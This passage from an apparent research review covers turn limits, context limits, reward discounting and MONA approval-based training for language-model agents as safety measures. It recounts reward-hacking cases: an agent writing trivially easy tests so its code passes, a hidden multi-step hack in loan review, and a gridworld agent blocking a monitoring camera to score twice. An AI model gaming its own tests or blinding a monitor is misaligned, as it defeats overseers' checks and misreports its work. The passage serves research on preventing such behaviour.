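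Rewarding good individual actions as well as final success may reduce this loss. When Zhu and colleagues used the exact value of each action as a reward in FrozenLake, the agent's performance held up much better under tight limits. GiGPO, a method that compares actions taken from the same situation in different attempts, also helped. With a quarter of the turns, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate was 38.4% with GiGPO, compared with 28.7% with rewards for the final result alone.

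Nobody can calculate exact values for most real tasks. With a quarter of the turns, the model trained with GiGPO solved 3.4% of the tool-use tasks, about the same as the untrained model's 3.0%. The researchers had a much stronger language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rate each action from 0 to 10 before the agent carried it out, but its ratings weren't consistently a good guide. Step-by-step rewards can make an agent less dependent on spare turns if someone can judge the steps accurately.

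A simpler remedy worked on all four kinds of task. BudgetMix, a method from Zhu and colleagues, gives each training task a random limit of between 10% and 100% of the usual number of turns. The prompt states the limit, and an agent that runs out of turns gets no reward. Compared with ordinary training, this raised success rates by an average of 7.5 percentage points with a quarter of the turns, 5.3 points with half and 4.0 points with three quarters. With all the turns available, the agents did about as well as ordinarily trained ones or slightly better.

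For the model in the table above, BudgetMix recovered between a third and a little over half of the loss from halving the agent's turns. In programming, for example, it raised the success rate at half the turns from 48.0% to 54.3%, compared with 59.0% for the ordinary agent with all its turns. Researchers who suddenly impose a limit on an agent trained without one will therefore overestimate the loss for a developer who has planned for the limit.

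Thinking longer before each action may not make up for taking fewer steps. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared longer reasoning with further actions in a web-browsing agent based on Google's Gemma 3 12B. Asking the agent to check again after it declared a task finished often led it to take further actions, and raised its success rate from about 23% to at least 28%. Using similar amounts of computation for longer reasoning, or for choosing among several candidate actions at each step, raised the rate by less than 3 points. The test had only 62 tasks, so a gain of five points is about three tasks. Still, it is plausible that when an agent can't see everything at the start, further actions help by revealing information that it couldn't get by reasoning alone.

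Better tools are another way to save turns. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) improved a coding agent's tools while they trained it. As training went on, the agent ran fewer tests on its repairs, even though it had a testing tool and received reminders. Their system then changed the tool that prepares the finished repair so that the same action also ran the relevant tests. It also added warnings when the agent was repeating itself and reminders to keep some steps for checking and submission. Without the new tools and reminders, the trained agent's success rate on three software-repair benchmarks was 4.7 to 7.7 points lower. We don't know how much of that difference came from saving steps.

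A developer who has to work under a turn limit would have good reason to build tools like these. With them, the limit would reduce the agent's performance less, but the agent could also do more between checks, which would weaken the limit as a safety measure.

### When do extra turns make little difference?

In some settings, agents lose almost nothing under a fairly low step limit. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Distillation for Scalable Device Control Benchmarking*, tested agents that operate simulated devices in homes, cars and phones. Their benchmark, SynthDCB, normally stops an agent after 20 turns. To measure the effect of this limit, they let runs that had reached it continue for up to 50 turns. These runs came from five of the strongest models on 180 tasks with goals such as bringing a bedroom to a certain temperature by a certain time.

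The extra turns raised the share of goals achieved by only 0.13 percentage points for each of the GPT models, compared with 3.1 points for DeepSeek and 14.7 points for Gemini. A Gemini model has the best overall score on the benchmark, so a limit of 20 turns would lower a leading model's score much more than the scores of the GPT and DeepSeek models. The effect of a turn limit on one model can therefore be a very poor estimate of its effect on another, even when both are highly capable.

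The same experiment shows that agents often carry on after they have done enough to reach the goal. The researchers stopped runs at turn 10, let the simulated world continue without the agent, and checked whether it reached the goal. Success rates were 19 to 45 points higher than when they counted only runs the agents had ended themselves by then. A limit that cuts off only unnecessary checking does almost no harm. But a simulated air conditioner keeps cooling the room after the agent stops, so the result may not carry over to tasks like software repair, where unfinished work stays unfinished. Each turn could also contain several commands, so 20 turns allowed many more than 20 actions.

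In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) compared two models on simulated customer-service work for an airline and a shop. On the airline tasks, GPT-OSS-20B reached its final success rate of 22.7% by turn 10. GLM-4-9B had completed 14.7% of the tasks by turn 10, 26.7% by turn 20 and 28.7% by turn 30. A ten-turn limit would therefore have placed GLM-4-9B below GPT-OSS-20B, even though it completed more tasks when given 30 turns.

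The researchers stopped GPT-OSS-20B at turn 15 in this comparison, so it couldn't have improved after that. In a separate test on the shop tasks, with limits of 10 to 80 turns, the model's success rate rose from 3.2% with 15 turns to 5.2% with 30 and then stopped rising. However, in the main experiment, the same model completed about 21% of the shop tasks with a limit of 15 turns. The researchers attribute such differences to randomness in the simulated customers, but this one is large enough to suggest that something else had also changed. Even if the result is accurate, it is weak evidence that turn limits do little harm to capable agents, because this agent failed about 95% of the time and so had little success to lose.

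### Limits during training

A step limit during training affects what the agent learns as well as what it can finish. Shen and colleagues trained their web agent with limits of 5, 10 or 20 steps. With five steps, it learned quickly at first but got worse as training continued. In later tests it often stopped too early, even when it was allowed many more steps. Part of the problem was that the agent learned only from its successful runs, and a short limit produced fewer and shorter ones.

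With a limit of 20 steps, the agent learned slowly because it was hard to tell which actions had contributed to a success. Early in training, it associated going back or clicking random links with high rewards. It recovered after several rounds, and the longer limit then worked better on complex websites that required exploration. On simpler websites, such as a discussion forum, the limit made little difference.

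Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of limits in *Elastic Horizon*, training a separate copy of a 7-billion-parameter model for each limit, from 10 to 80 turns. In AppWorld, where the agent completes tasks across simulated apps such as email and payments, the score rose from about 17% with 10 turns to about 60% with 30, then stayed roughly level up to 60 turns. On a benchmark of function calls, which needs less coordination, the score levelled off at around 20 turns. The researchers expect scores to level off at higher limits as agents become able to solve harder tasks.

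Both teams also compared fixed limits with limits that changed during training. Shen and colleagues raised the limit in stages from 10 to 30 steps. Zhang and colleagues kept adjusting it to ten turns more than the agent had needed for 90% of its recent successes. The table gives average success rates for Shen and colleagues' web agent and for a 14-billion-parameter model trained by Zhang and colleagues.

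| Benchmark | Short fixed limit | Long fixed limit | Changing limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebVoyager (live websites) | 59.1% (10 steps) | 45.2% (30 steps) | 64.8% |
| WebArena (copies of websites) | 23.8% (10 steps) | 19.0% (30 steps) | 26.1% |
| AppWorld | 56.6% (15 turns) | 65.8% (50 turns) | 77.9% |
| Function calls | 68.8% (15 turns) | 64.1% (50 turns) | 73.6% |

In three of the four cases, the agent did better with the short fixed limit than with the long one. On WebVoyager, training with a fixed limit of 30 steps left the agent below the 55.8% success rate it had before training. Comparing only the two fixed limits makes a cap on turns look better than it is, because the long limit did badly by making learning harder, and a developer without a cap could avoid that problem by changing the limit as training progresses. Compared with that alternative, the short limit lowered success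 by 2 to 6 points on three benchmarks and by 21 points on AppWorld.

### Limits on context

A limit on context can harm an agent even more. *LEXIHORIZON* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026) trained a web-search agent to answer difficult questions. The search engine was sensitive to the exact wording of a query, so the agent often had to rephrase its searches many times. The paper compared budgets of about 128,000 and 64,000 tokens.

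| Measure | 128,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers on XBench | 59.8% | 22.8% |
| Correct answers on WebWalkerQA | 35.9% | 15.6% |
| Correct answers on BrowseComp-ZH | 38.5% | 12.8% |
| Runs that ended with a valid answer | 99.9% | 67.0% |

Unfinished searches account for only about half of the fall in correct answers. If the agent with the smaller budget had been as accurate as the agent with the larger budget whenever it gave an answer, it would have scored about 40% on XBench instead of 22.8%. The rest of the loss seems to come from what the agent learned in training. Many of its training searches hit the limit before it found an answer, so they earned no reward. Eventually it made only short, incomplete searches, and the reward fell so close to zero that it had almost nothing to learn from.

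The same limit might have reduced the agent's performance far less if it had applied only after training. The agent with the larger budget kept all of its own reasoning but the full text of only its five most recent search results. In 95% of its test runs, it ended with fewer than about 28,400 tokens in its active context. A 64,000-token limit that counted only text still in the active context would rarely have restricted the agent.

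Similarly, Hamrick and colleagues found that limiting MuZero's search did much more harm when the limit also applied during training. For turn limits, the best approach is probably to mix long and short training runs. An agent needs long runs to learn how to explore and recover, and BudgetMix's results suggest that it also needs short ones to learn how to work within a limit.

### Stopping and handing over

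Nearly all of these experiments treat a run that exceeds its limit as a failure, or at least give it no credit for unfinished work. Some safety proposals are less severe. Under Osogami's scheme, an agent that reaches its limit can consult a person. With a ten-turn limit, the agent could still complete the forty-turn repair of the online shop, with three handovers after turns 10, 20 and 30. The handovers would take up the person's time, and the agent could lose something by waiting.

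None of the experiments measured that loss. It would depend on how quickly a person could understand the agent's work, which is probably easier after the agent has written a failing test than halfway through a large edit. The protection from a step limit would depend on this too. If people approved every request without checking the work, the agent could carry out the same long sequence of actions as an agent without a limit, but with pauses.

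## What happens when a language model's training discounts later rewards?

In the most direct test so far, language-model agents succeeded less often on tasks of roughly 15 to 35 turns when their training discounted later rewards. On shorter tasks, discounting has made little difference, and in one game it helped. Discounting also rewards an agent for finishing in fewer turns, which may have caused much of the drop in success on the longer tasks, so the drop doesn't directly show how much worse an agent would do with a shorter-term goal.

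### How credit reaches an early turn

Suppose the coding agent fixes the shop's tax bug in 40 turns and earns its only reward, 1, when the tests pass at the end. The training method determines how strongly each turn is reinforced. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model attempts the same task several times. Every turn in an attempt gets the same credit, based on how that attempt's reward compares with the group's average, so a turn spent finding the faulty line gets as much as one spent reading the wrong file.

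Other methods credit each turn with the discounted rewards that follow it. If the attempt ends at turn T with a reward of R, turn t gets γᵀ⁻ᵗR. With γ = 0.95, the first of the 40 turns gets about 0.135R, compared with about 0.38R for the first turn of a 20-turn repair.

These figures treat a turn as one step. If each token counts as a step, the same γ discounts early tokens far more heavily. Zhang reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 writes about 23,000 tokens on an average problem from a hard mathematics competition. With a γ of 0.99 per token, the first of those tokens would get less than one part in 10¹⁰⁰ of the credit. For it to get half, γ would have to be about 0.99997.

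This is one reason most language-model training sets γ to 1. Another is that GRPO usually treats the whole interaction as one action, so there are no later steps to discount. Attempts also have a maximum length, so the total reward stays finite without discounting. *GEM* criticizes training without discounting because it removes the incentive to solve problems quickly. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) raises a similar concern that an undiscounted reasoning model has no reason to stop if more sampling keeps improving its accuracy. So people seem to set γ to 1 more because it is convenient than because they have measured what discounting would lose.

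### A test on long tasks

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made such a measurement in *ProCredit*. They trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on 90 tasks from AppWorld, the collection of simulated apps, with a limit of 50 turns per attempt. They repeated each training run three times and tested the models on 168 other tasks.

AppWorld measures success by checking the final state of the apps. If a user asks the agent to move a wake-up alarm and switch off two others, there are three checks, one for each alarm. ProCredit runs the checks after every turn and rewards the agent for each additional check that passes. A turn that only looks something up gets no immediate reward, and neither would a turn that writes a test for the shop's tax bug.

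Each turn's credit has two parts. The first compares the attempt's total undiscounted reward with that of other attempts at the same task. The second adds up the rewards from that turn to the end, including the reward for final success, and subtracts the average over all turns of all attempts at the task. Ma and colleagues changed γ only in the second part. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, with the standard deviation across the three runs.

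| Model size (parameters) | ProCredit, γ = 1 | ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion | 71.5 ± 0.5 | 68.5 ± 2.5 | 66.3 ± 1.3 |
| 9 billion | 78.2 ± 2.6 | 68.2 ± 5.7 | 72.8 ± 1.0 |
| 35 billion | 78.7 ± 0.9 | 65.1 ± 7.4 | 75.0 ± 0.6 |

Discounting lowered completion by about 3, 10 and 13.5 percentage points. The two larger models did worse with discounted ProCredit than with GRPO, even though GRPO doesn't use progress information. GiGPO, which compares turns taken from the same situation, showed a similar pattern when given the same progress rewards, with discounting lowering completion by 0.1, 5.5 and 17.4 points.

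A γ of 0.95 isn't especially severe here. It gives an effective horizon of 20 turns, while the 4- and 9-billion-parameter agents trained without discounting averaged 16 to 34 turns per task, depending on difficulty.

### Why did discounting do so much harm?

Ma and colleagues blame what they call a length tax. Each extra turn takes 5% off the credit that earlier turns receive from later rewards, whether the agent spends the turn checking its work or repeating itself. With γ = 0.95, the shortest attempt received the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of the groups in which every attempt succeeded. When the researchers recalculated the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1, the share fell to between 5% and 16%.

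The agents did learn to take fewer turns. The next table shows average turns and success rates for the two models whose results Ma and colleagues broke down by difficulty. Each cell gives the figure for γ = 1 first, then the figure for γ = 0.95.

| Tasks | 4B: turns | 4B: success | 9B: turns | 9B: success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 18.4 → 15.5 | 93.3% → 92.6% | 16.4 → 14.0 | 95.2% → 88.6% |
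| Medium | 23.9 → 20.2 | 73.8% → 69.0% | 21.5 → 18.0 | 78.7% → 64.8% |
| Hard | 33.7 → 29.3 | 20.2% → 17.9% | 31.2 → 24.1 | 19.4% → 9.8% |

They conclude that discounting removed steps that the medium and hard tasks needed. The losses were indeed largest on those tasks, although the 9-billion-parameter model also lost nearly seven points on easy ones.

An agent that faithfully pursued the discounted goal might accept some of these losses to finish sooner. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the only reward comes at the end and γ is close enough to 1, the best available policy has the highest possible success rate and, among policies with that rate, the shortest successful attempts. Below some threshold, which depends on the task, a quicker policy that fails more often can score better. In a simplified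 version of the paper's example, a gamble succeeds 80% of the time in two steps, while a safe route always succeeds in three. The gamble scores 0.8γ and the safe route γ², so the gamble wins once γ drops below 0.8.

Discounting roughly halved the 9-billion-parameter agent's success rate on hard tasks. By the same arithmetic, with γ = 0.95, an agent that succeeds half as often needs its successful attempts to be about 13 turns shorter to earn the same discounted reward, but this agent's attempts were only about seven turns shorter. On medium tasks, training with discounting left the discounted reward about the same, and on easy tasks it raised it. These comparisons are approximate because the average lengths include failed attempts. Still, on hard tasks the agent seems to have earned less even in discounted reward, which suggests that discounting made it learn worse as well as changing what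 it was learning to do.

One possible cause is the average that ProCredit subtracts. If two successful attempts last 20 and 40 turns and γ = 0.95, the average credit per turn is about 0.50, ignoring the progress rewards. The first turns get 0.38 and 0.135, which are both below average, so training discourages the actions taken there even though both attempts succeeded. Over very many attempts, this effect would largely cancel out, because the same average is subtracted whichever first action the agent chose. With eight attempts per task, it could add a lot of noise.

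### Does discounting do more harm to larger models?

The losses of 3, 10 and 13.5 points are weak evidence that a short optimization horizon does more harm as models improve. Such a trend would fit the earlier argument that agents with accurate predictions can lose more from a cap.

This evidence comes from only three models, all from one family and tested in one environment. The largest is also built differently. Its full name, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, indicates that it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token, though it was by far the strongest of the three before training. Results also varied widely between runs. The loss at 35 billion parameters exceeds the loss at 9 billion by 3.6 points, but with three runs per setting, the standard error of that difference is about 5.6 points. The difference in loss between the smallest and largest models is clearer, at 10.5 points with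 a standard error of about 4.5. GiGPO's losses also rose with model size, which makes a chance result less likely, but the pattern could still be specific to AppWorld or to these models.

Discounting might also hurt better models more because of how the training method works. When every attempt in a group of attempts at the same task succeeds, the undiscounted part of the credit is zero, so the whole learning signal comes from the discounted part. A model that succeeds more often will tend to have more of these groups, in which discounting mostly trains it to finish sooner. Ma and colleagues tried discounting only in such groups. The 4-billion-parameter model's score didn't fall. The 9-billion-parameter model lost 4.5 points, a little under half of what it lost with discounting in every group, and the 35-billion-parameter model lost 4.3 points, about a third of its full loss.

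The rest of the loss appeared only when discounting also covered groups containing failures. Discounting gives shorter successes more credit in those groups too, so this part of the loss could come from more pressure to be brief, weaker learning about early turns, or both.

It is equally uncertain how much a stricter cap would hurt performance. The first part of the credit was never discounted, so every turn in these experiments still received some full-strength credit for eventual success. Removing that credit could hurt performance more. But Ma and colleagues note that the two parts reward different goals when γ is below 1, and an agent with a single consistent goal might learn better.

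### Where discounting did little harm or helped

Discounting helped in *GEM*'s number-guessing game, where it led the model to use binary search. The fastest strategy in this game is also the most successful, so a penalty on length encourages the agent to play well. The agent didn't become short-sighted either. A first guess of 25 is no more likely to be right than 3, and its advantage appears only on later turns. The game is short enough that a moderate discount leaves those turns with most of their weight.

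Other experiments varied γ on fairly short tasks. *Back to the Definition* (2026) used ALFWorld, a set of household chores described in text, and WebShop, where an agent finds and buys products. *Tracking the Moving Frontier* (2026) also used WebShop. In *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, Ding, Le and colleagues (2025) used their method, GTPO, to train a model to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code, with at most three turns per problem. The table gives success rates, with the value of γ in parentheses.

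| Experiment | Low γ | Middle γ | High γ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Back to the Definition*, ALFWorld | 95.6% (0.8) | 96.4% (0.95) | 96.9% (0.99) |
| *Back to the Definition*, WebShop | 76.3% (0.8) | 78.1% (0.95) | 81.0% (0.99) |
| *Tracking the Moving Frontier*, WebShop | 63.1% (0.7) | 67.9% (0.95) | 67.3% (1) |
| Ding and colleagues, mathematics | 45.4% (0.5) | 46.9% (0.9) | 46.2% (1) |

Even an effective horizon of three to five steps lowered success by only 1 to 5 points in ALFWorld and WebShop. The mathematics results are weaker evidence about long horizons, since with three turns and γ = 0.9, the first turn keeps 81% of the final reward. It is also doubtful that discounting improved the mathematics results. The scores for γ = 1 are identical on both benchmarks to those of a version that also lacked GTPO's partial rewards for near-misses. When Ding and colleagues added discounting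 without those partial rewards, the average score fell from 46.2% to 45.3%.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explores why discounted credit might be useful. In ALFWorld, a 1.5-billion-parameter agent scored 85.9% when trained with one undiscounted credit for the whole attempt, and 84.6% when trained with credit for individual steps, discounted at γ = 0.95. Training with an equal mixture of the two raised the score to 93.1%, and a mixture that gave step credit more weight wherever the model's response was unusually uncertain raised it to 96.9%.

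The step credit compares what happened after the agent faced the same observation in different attempts. If one attempt finished five steps later and another fifteen, discounting gives them different credit, whereas undiscounted credit for a single final reward would treat them as equal. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdaStep* that this comparison is noisy, because the reward after a step also depends on later actions, the environment and the attempt's length. They reduce the weight of step credit where such variation dominates. This noise could explain why each kind of credit worked better combined with the other than alone.

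The ALFWorld ablation doesn't isolate γ, because the step and whole-attempt versions also differ in what they compare. The reported spread comes from repeated tests of one trained model, so it leaves out the variation between training runs, which was large in AppWorld. The tasks were also short. The finished agent averaged about ten steps per attempt in a sample of 128 attempts, nearly all of them successful.

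In a ten-step ALFWorld success with γ = 0.8, the first step gets about 13% of the final reward, the same share as the first turn of a 40-turn success with γ = 0.95. Yet lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.8 reduced success in ALFWorld by only 1.3 points. Giving early steps little credit evidently needn't do much harm by itself, at least where the chores are simple and success is already above 95%.

Some developers want discounting to encourage brevity. Moonshot AI trains its research agent, *Kimi Researcher*, by multiplying the reward for each step of a correct attempt by the discount factor γ once for every step that remains, so that the agent learns to explore more efficiently. Ayoub and colleagues discounted only the reasoning tokens in mathematics problems and got much shorter answers with about the same accuracy. They gave the discounted models more attempts during training to keep the total number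 of tokens comparable.

### Is there any evidence of lost foresight?

The best evidence comes from reasoning within a single response. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different per-token discount factors. When the discount factor for correct-answer rewards was too low, the model performed worse and switched approaches more often, quickly dropping any that didn't seem to lead straight to an answer. The researchers suggest that only the tokens shortly before the answer received much reward, so the model undervalued the intermediate steps needed to reach it.

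Repeatedly changing approach looks more like short-sightedness than a preference for brevity, since it isn't an efficient way to finish. But this explanation is still a hypothesis, because the reward in these experiments also depended directly on response length, and the researchers didn't compare models trained with and without discounting that wrote equally long answers.

### Does γ mean the same thing in a game?

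The same value of γ can limit a language-model agent's effective horizon much more or much less than a game program's. MuZero's effective horizons were 100 and 200 steps, and each step was one game action. A language-model agent can complete a whole software repair in twenty turns of text, because one turn may contain a long plan or a script that does the work of dozens of commands.

A language-model agent can also change how much it does in a turn. A chess program can't make two moves at once to avoid a discount, but a coding agent can edit a file and run the tests in the same command. A per-turn discount rewards the agent for combining steps in this way. Its effective horizon stays at 20 turns, but it does more work in those turns. A per-token discount would remove this incentive but would penalize careful reasoning.

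The timing of the reward also matters. An Atari agent can pursue quicker points, but a coding agent with one reward at the end has no smaller, earlier reward to pursue instead. Its discounted reward depends only on whether it succeeds and how quickly. Go is a closer comparison, except that a coding agent can save steps by declaring its task finished, which a Go program can't do.

Trainers can also cap the optimization horizon at the end of a task, without discounting rewards within it. None of Ma and colleagues' agents, discounted or not, received reward for events after an attempt ended. Cohen's boxed agent has a limit of this kind, and its trainers could leave rewards within the episode undiscounted (γ = 1). The AppWorld losses are therefore evidence about caps that are short compared with the task, such as a one-turn horizon with an approval reward, but little evidence about a cap at the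 task's end.

### Separating foresight from length

To find out how much of the loss comes from the length penalty, researchers could train three copies of the same model, each over many runs. The first would have no discount, and the second would have a γ of 0.95. The third would also have no discount but would receive a small penalty for each turn, shared equally across the attempt and adjusted until its attempts were as short as the second's. If the third copy's performance fell as much as the second's, pressure to be brief would explain the result. If it fell less, discounting would also be doing harm in some other way.

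Measuring foresight requires different tasks, in which an early reward competes with a later one and both routes take equally long. In the shop repair, patching the faulty line at once might pass a check on turn 3, but a later edit could bring the bug back. Writing a test first would delay the first passed check until turn 5 but make final success more likely. If both routes last 40 turns, an agent that only dislikes long attempts has no reason to skip writing the test, but an agent that undervalues later rewards does.

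## Can an overseer's approval replace learning from long-run outcomes?

Game programs can play well with a short search because their value functions were trained on the results of whole games. A strict cap on the optimization horizon rules out this kind of learning. With a one-turn horizon, the agent can't learn anything about its first turn from the result of a forty-turn repair.

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) replaces learning from long-run outcomes with an approval reward, which is the overseer's forecast of how useful each action will be. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want and needs at least two actions that would not be rewarded separately to do so.

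### From the ordinary objective to MONA

The ordinary objective is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, and setting γ to 0 leaves only R₁. MONA maximizes R₁ + A, where A is the approval reward.

Suppose the agent repairing the online shop gets a reward of 0.2 when a first check passes and 1 if the whole repair succeeds, with no discount for delay. If it starts by patching the faulty line, the check passes immediately and the repair has a 60% chance of success. If it writes a test first, the check passes a few turns later, but the chance of success rises to 80%.

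| Training objective | Patch at once | Write a test first | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All rewards | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 | 0 + 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 | Test |
| Immediate reward only | 0.2 | 0 | Patch |
| Immediate reward plus accurate approval | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 | 0 + 1.0 = 1.0 | Test |
| Immediate reward plus approval that underrates tests | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 | 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 | Patch |

In the last row, an agent with the ordinary objective would eventually learn that tests lead to higher reward, but a MONA agent wouldn't, because its results never change the overseer's approval.

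The change to the training procedure is small. The trainer collects complete attempts as usual, splits them into one-step episodes, adds the overseer's approval to each step's reward, and runs a standard learning algorithm. The agent can still work over many turns and read everything that has happened so far.

### An overseer in place of a value function

A MONA agent that optimizes perfectly makes the same choice as a one-step search that uses the overseer's estimate of the future as its value function.

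Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent behaves optimally over the whole task if the approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would collect after the action. They also prove that if the approval equals the future reward that some expert would collect, the agent does at least as well as that expert. It can do better because it picks the action with the highest approval, while an imitator would copy the expert's poor choices too.

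Both results assume exact approval, but the worst-case reasoning about value errors in one-step search also applies to errors in approval. Suppose the overseer forecasts the probability that the repair will succeed, and each forecast is wrong by at most one percentage point. The agent may choose an action that lowers the true probability by two points. If this happened on every turn before the last, the probability of success could fall by 78 points over a forty-turn task.

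Consistent errors in an overseer's judgement, such as underrating tests, would do far more damage than random errors, which would sometimes favour the better action. A game program's value function can also have consistent errors, but training corrects them when the program loses games that the function had rated as likely wins.

### Why can't the overseer wait for the results?

An overseer who sees whether the test helped before approving it may end up rewarding cheating. If approval rises whenever things turn out well, an action that sets up a later cheat will get more approval when the cheat succeeds, even if the overseer doesn't notice the cheat.

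Farquhar and colleagues therefore require that approval not depend on the observed consequences of the agent's action. This excludes a common way to produce step-by-step rewards automatically, which is to play out the rest of the task and score the action by the result. They order the possible kinds of approval roughly from safest to least safe:

| Basis of the approval | Main drawback |
| --- | --- |
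| How the overseer expects to finish the task after this action | Excludes plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| How useful the overseer expects the action to be if the agent continues | Excludes plans whose benefits the overseer can't see |
| A forecast from a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee that a hack will pay and rate it highly |
| The result when the overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The agent may learn to nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
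| The result when the agent finishes the task in a simulator | Prevents only hacks that depend on something missing from the simulator |
| The real result | Same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second option to be best in many cases and used it in their main experiments. It relies on the fact that people can often recognize a good plan they couldn't have produced themselves.

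Even when the overseer judges well, the agent benefits from making its current action look better than it is. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into a single step. Coding agents can do a great deal in one turn by running a script, so each step has to be small enough for the overseer to judge.

### What happened in the experiments?

In the main language-model experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short Python problems in two turns. On the first turn, it wrote ten tests, which a second model scored for validity and correctness but not for whether they covered the whole problem. On the second turn, Gemini wrote a program and earned reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed.

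With ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order. Its program then returned the list unchanged and passed every test. The MONA agent had the same reward scheme, but the second turn's reward didn't influence what it learned about the first. It earned less measured reward but did better on held-out tests that neither agent had written. The MONA agent also tried writing easy tests during training, but nothing reinforced that strategy.

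The approval here was useful even though the judge ignored coverage. But the starting point was artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They think this affected learning in subtle ways.

In a second two-turn task, an agent reviewed loan applications. Under ordinary training, it learned a hidden multi-step hack. MONA prevented this, but the hacking returned when approval depended on simulated outcomes.

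The tasks had only two turns, so the cap could remove at most one later reward. They therefore provide little evidence about whether an overseer can guide the first turn of a forty-turn repair.

Farquhar and colleagues studied longer episodes in a gridworld, a simple simulated board. An agent had up to 50 steps to push boxes into a hole and earned a reward of 1 for each box. The designers wanted only one box pushed in, and a camera monitoring the hole ended the episode once it detected one. By blocking the camera, the agent could push in two boxes and collect the reward twice.

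The researchers computed the value function of a policy that did the task as intended. They added random noise to it, used the result as approval, and varied both the noise and the number of steps the agent optimized over. With exact approval, the one-step agent pushed in one box, as intended. Longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera. With noisier approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking.

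They also tested the agent without approval. It then needed a longer horizon to complete the task, although with a one-step horizon it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval. Capping the horizon without approval was safe here mostly because the agent didn't achieve much.

The safe range of horizons also depended on how many steps the hack took. When the researchers changed the board so that blocking the camera required more boxes, agents could optimize over more steps before they began to hack. In real work, nobody knows the length of the shortest hack. Performance also doesn't always rise with the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a small decision problem in which a one-step agent earns 91 and a two-step agent earns −91, because the plan that looks best over two steps leads to a large loss later.

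The gridworld shows that good approval can replace a learned value function. The researchers could compute that approval because they knew the board's rules and exactly what they wanted the agent to do, so the result doesn't show where good approval would come from without that knowledge.

### Is the lost reward a real loss?

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA will earn less reward than ordinary training almost by definition, because only ordinary training maximizes total reward. They still think MONA could exceed human performance, because an overseer can approve a plan nobody would have thought of, as long as its benefits are clear once the agent proposes it.

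AlphaGo's Move 37 does not meet that condition, and in Go, missing such a move has only a downside. The reward exactly matches the goal of winning, so whenever the overseer's forecast differs from the true odds of winning, the overseer is wrong.

When the reward is flawed, the capped agent misses good strategies that the overseer can't foresee, but it also avoids bad strategies that score well. The cap improves real performance if avoiding the bad strategies helps more than missing the good ones hurts, as it did in the Python task. A developer who looked only at measured reward would have concluded that MONA made the agent worse.

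The second effect may well be common in software work. *SpecBench* (2026) describes tests in which AI systems repeatedly revised code to raise a public score, while researchers tracked a private score that better reflected the real goal. Reward hacking was common, and the gap between the two scores widened as revisions continued. These results don't show that training on an overseer's approval would have worked better, because the overseer might also have approved changes that raised only the public score.

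Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for more capable agents than those of 2025, because people might not be able to detect or fix such agents' hacks. They didn't recommend it for the systems of 2025, which they thought posed limited risks, and said developers should first try better monitoring. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all.

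### Can a model learn to give approval?

People can't rate every turn of the many thousands of attempts in a training run, so the overseer would usually have to be another model. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried this in the same gridworld. In the original project's reference results, ordinary training led to hacking 91.5% of the time. MONA training with exact approval never led to hacking and produced the intended behavior 99.9% of the time.

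Heath replaced the exact approval with two small trained models. One estimated the probability that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it would lead to hacking. The approval was the first estimate minus the second. The best agent trained this way never hacked either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

This result probably overstates how much learned approval hurts performance. The agent may not have had time to learn, since it trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original project. Most settings had only one run. The short training also makes the absence of hacking weak evidence of safety, because an agent that can hardly push a box into a hole is unlikely to manage a hack that involves two boxes.

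Heath's overseer also had an advantage that a real one would lack. Training a model to predict hacking requires someone to label examples of it, but MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognize the hack.

The overseer also needs the right information. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) trained a simulated lunar lander to meet a requirement that its hand-written reward left out. Step-by-step comparisons based on the true objective taught the requirement better than ordinary training on the flawed reward did. A language-model judge could also teach the requirement, but the results varied drastically with the flight descriptions it read.

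### Judging each turn of a longer task

No one seems to have published a test of MONA on long language-model tasks. The closest evidence comes from training methods that add a judge's credit for each turn to the usual reward for the final result.

*Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to research open-ended questions on the web and write reports. Each question came with a rubric listing what a good report should contain. When the agent opened a page, a larger model compared it with the rubric and the evidence the agent had already found, then gave credit for anything new. A search earned credit if the agent later opened a useful page from its results. It could also earn a little credit for useful text in the results themselves.

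In the standard version, each research turn received only its own judged credit (γ = 0). In a second version, each turn also received the judged credit of later turns, discounted at γ = 0.95. The standard version averaged 61.7 points across four benchmarks, compared with 59.9 for the second version and 58.2 for training on the final result alone.

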